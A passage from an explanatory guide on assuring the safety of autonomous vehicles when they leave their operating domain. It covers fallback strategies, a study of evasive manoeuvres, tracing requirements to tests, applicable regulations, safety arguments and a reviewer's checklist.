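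Cruise had a graded set of fallbacks for malfunctions. In order of increasing severity, a car finished its shift, returned to the depot under stricter limits, or pulled over. If its main driving function was partly lost, it used a backup to steer out of places such as junctions while slowing down, and if that function was lost completely, it stopped quickly in its lane. These levels depend on how well the car can still drive, but after a collision the choice must also depend on whether anyone might be touching the car.

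### When there is no time to stop

Sometimes braking can't prevent a collision, and the fallback has to include steering. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) examines a case where a truck suddenly blocks a car's road at a T-junction. The paper combines STPA with the hazard analysis and risk assessment used under ISO 26262, and adds a *state machine*, a diagram of the states a system can be in and the events that move it between them.

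The state machine is the most useful addition for excursions. It has separate states for an imminent collision, recovery after a successful manoeuvre, and a failed manoeuvre. A team using it must decide what the car does after its fallback fails, such as turning on its hazard lights and calling the emergency services.

Arab and colleagues ran 1,880 simulations with different speeds, times to collision and road friction. In the 1,165 runs on a dry road, steering avoided the truck in 81% and emergency braking in 45%. Steering also cut the average impact speed from 18.9 to about 9 km/h.

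These results provide little evidence about excursions because the simulations assume that the car correctly detects everything around it. They also cover only one junction and one truck speed. Only eight runs compared narrow and wide gaps. In the narrow gap, attempts to steer round the truck never reduced the harm, while braking reduced it half the time.

Friction matters just as much. Ignoring any delay, a car travelling at speed *v* can stop before an obstacle if the time to collision is at least

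*t* = *v* / (2*μg*)

At 50 km/h this is 0.7 seconds on a dry road (*μ* = 1) and 2.4 seconds on a slippery one (*μ* = 0.3). With one second to collision and friction below 0.3, the simulated car could not avoid the truck at any of the speeds tested. Ice can therefore take the car outside its domain and also remove both of its means of avoiding a collision.

Arab and colleagues claim 100% coverage of hazards and unsafe control actions, but "by construction". Their software generates a test for everything on the list, which doesn't show that the list is complete. Their own formula for the number of tests is also demanding. To estimate the success rate in each cell of the test grid to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a team would need

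*n* = ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 738

runs per cell. The dry-road sweep has one run in each of its 1,165 cells. It gives a useful map of where steering might help, but not a reliable success rate for any one combination of speed and distance. The manuscript was still awaiting journal review.

### From a scenario to a test

In Activity 26, developers show that the system carries out its fallback. They can do this only if they have written requirements specific enough for a test to show whether the system meets them. "The shuttle shall respond safely to deep water" is too vague. A better version is "The shuttle shall stop at least 5 metres before water of unknown depth."

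Adding that distance exposes a weakness in the earlier plan to approach the underpass at 24 km/h. With the delay and braking assumed earlier, and water detected from 25 metres away, the shuttle would stop about half a metre from the edge. To leave 5 metres, it has to stop within 20:

2*v* + *v*² / 4 = 20

This gives *v* = 5.8 m/s, or about 21 km/h, so the developer should set the limit at 20 km/h.

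Each requirement should trace back to a scenario and forward to a test. The first three rows below use unsafe control actions from the STPA, and the last applies the lesson from the Cruise collision.

| Scenario | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| UCA-2: continues when the water ahead is 30 cm deep | Stop at least 5 m before water of unknown depth | Approach a flooded dip on a closed track at 20 km/h, by day and by night, with mud on the slope |
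| UCA-6: stops in the water when it could drive out | Keep moving at walking pace while the wheels grip and the way out is clear | Trigger the "outside" verdict when the empty shuttle is already in the water |
| UCA-12: the assistant approves a crossing with a pedestrian in the way | Confirm a clear path with its own sensors before moving off | Delay her pictures by four seconds and move a dummy into the road |
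| Pulls over with a person underneath | Stay still after hitting a person until someone confirms that nobody is under the shuttle | Place a dummy underneath and give the software a false "side impact" |

The false reading in the last test matters because a shuttle tested only with correct impact data could pass and still repeat the Cruise accident.

Hawkins and colleagues accept simulation for conditions that are too dangerous or rare to test on a road, if the developer can justify the model. A simulated flood, for example, would need realistic reflections. Developers can also feed a simulation with data from real sensors and other components. *Formal verification*, which proves properties of a mathematical model, could show that the software never moves the shuttle before receiving a confirmation, but not that the person who gave it had looked under the shuttle.

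Tracing becomes harder as the analysis grows. Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA*, analysed electric air taxis flying between London Heliport and Silverstone. They found 317 unsafe control actions and gave each a number that identifies the phase of the analysis, the command and how it was wrong. They derived 377 causal factors and 432 requirements from the 110 highest-priority actions, then reduced the requirements to 124 distinct high-priority ones. Of these, 56 revealed gaps in existing aviation rules or procedures.

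Their numbering makes individual findings easy to follow. However, 207 unsafe control actions were not analysed for causes. Prioritising was reasonable given the volume, but a reviewer should ask to see the list of those 207 and find out who decides when to return to it.

### What the law requires

Rules for road vehicles already prescribe parts of the fallback. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping with a driver in the seat. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h. When the system can no longer continue, it must request that the driver take over, and if the driver does not respond, it must bring the car to a standstill. Except after a severe failure, it must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before starting to stop the car. For a planned event, such as the end of the permitted road, the request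 must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it if the driver does not respond.

The 10 seconds gives most drivers plenty of time to take hold of the wheel, but it is much less than the drivers in Merat and colleagues' study needed to steer steadily. A developer can therefore comply with the regulation and still need to analyse a difficult period after the handover.

The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, dated 5 August 2022, applies to fully automated vehicles such as the shuttle. It requires the system to recognise the limits of its domain and respond when conditions fall outside them. If the system can't continue safely, it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without relying on a driver.

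The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024. Under the Act, the government authorises automated driving for stated locations and circumstances. If a vehicle can ask a person inside to take over, it must also deal safely with getting no response. In 2025 the government planned to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027, with much of the detail left to secondary legislation.

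A broader UN regulation for automated driving systems was due for a vote in June 2026, so developers should check its status before finalising their requirements. Legal compliance alone would not be enough to choose a fallback. Regulation No. 157 allows a car to stop in its own lane, which could be the wrong place during a flood or in front of a fire engine.

### The safety argument and its weakest links

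In Activity 27, developers assemble the evidence into an argument that the system remains sufficiently safe outside its domain. Hawkins and colleagues support that claim with three others:

1. **The system is aware when it is leaving.** The developer justifies how the system interprets the boundary, and shows that the team has found and mitigated the hazardous recognition errors.
2. **The system has a strategy that keeps it safe outside.** The team has identified the hazardous scenarios, the strategy minimises their risk, and the system implements the strategy.
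3. **The system stays safe as it crosses the boundary.** The team has a correct transition model, has used it to find unsafe transitions, and has minimised their risk.

The structure is sound, and a reviewer can use it to find missing evidence quickly. Its weakest part is the claim that the team has identified the hazardous scenarios. SACE has a separate activity for validating scenarios inside the domain, but Stage 7 has no equivalent, even though conditions outside the domain are harder to list. The claim depends on one analysis report and a necessarily incomplete description of the environment.

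The testing has a similar gap. Developers verify the fallback using the Stage 8 process, which checks whether the tests cover enough features and combinations *inside* the domain. A team that followed it literally could test the shuttle's emergency stop thoroughly on roads with up to 5 cm of water but never in deeper water. The team should add test conditions from its inside/outside table.

The argument also has to show separately that the strategy is right and that the system implements it. Cruise's taxi did what its software was designed to do after a side impact, so it would have passed tests of whether it pulled over on command. Only reviewing the justification for the strategy could have revealed that the command was wrong, so the justification deserves more of a reviewer's time than the test results.

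The first two claims also depend on each other. Suppose the shuttle recognises 90% of excursions and its fallback succeeds in 95% of those. It then handles only 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of excursions as intended, although each figure looks acceptable on its own.

"Minimised" is a weaker requirement than "sufficiently safe". If every option in a flooded underpass is dangerous, the developer can choose the least dangerous one and the risk can still be unacceptable. The remedy may be to keep the shuttle off that road.

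### A reviewer's checklist

The reviewer should not have taken part in the analysis and should know the place well enough to challenge the findings. Before reading them, the reviewer should use local records, such as flood reports and road closures, to list ten excursions. If several are missing from the analysis, the team needs to look for more excursions before anyone checks the details.

| What to check | Evidence to look for | Sign of a hollow analysis |
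|---|---|---|
| Excursions | Contributions from local people; combinations with a shared cause; reasons for deletions | Every excursion is a type of weather |
| Recognition errors | Early, late, false, missed and unstable verdicts, with measured error rates | "Sensor failure" is the only cause |
| Transitions | All twelve, including a change of mode and a boundary crossing at the same time | Nobody has considered switching on outside the domain |
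| Fallback | Unsafe control actions for the fallback's own commands, and a response if it fails | Every row ends with "performs a minimal risk manoeuvre" |
| Handover | Trials with realistic workload, delays and staffing | The operator is always free and alert |
| Traceability | Links from scenario to requirement to test, and back | Requirements repeat the scenario with "shall not" added |
| Simulation | Comparison with real runs in similar conditions | 100% coverage of the team's own list |
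| Field data | Independent records as well as vehicle logs | The absence of reports counts as proof of safety |
| Assumptions | Named owners, thresholds and dates for the next check | No assumption has ever changed |

A sample is usually enough to test the links. Suppose that one scenario in five has no matching test. If the reviewer picks ten scenarios at random from a long list, the chance of finding at least one gap is

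1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

The reviewer should also pick a few tests and check which scenario each one addresses. Tests that match no scenario often come from an older project and may use that project's speeds and road conditions.

Having a second team repeat part of the analysis is worthwhile for the most serious findings, because results vary so much between analysts. The reviewer should also watch at least one fallback test with the remote assistant at her normal desk and the other nine shuttles sending requests, so that the test includes the request queue.

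The reviewer can also check the design history. If the team changed nothing about the vehicle, the route or the staffing after the analysis, the reviewer should ask why. The system may have been well designed from the start, or the team may have written the analysis to fit decisions the developer had already made.
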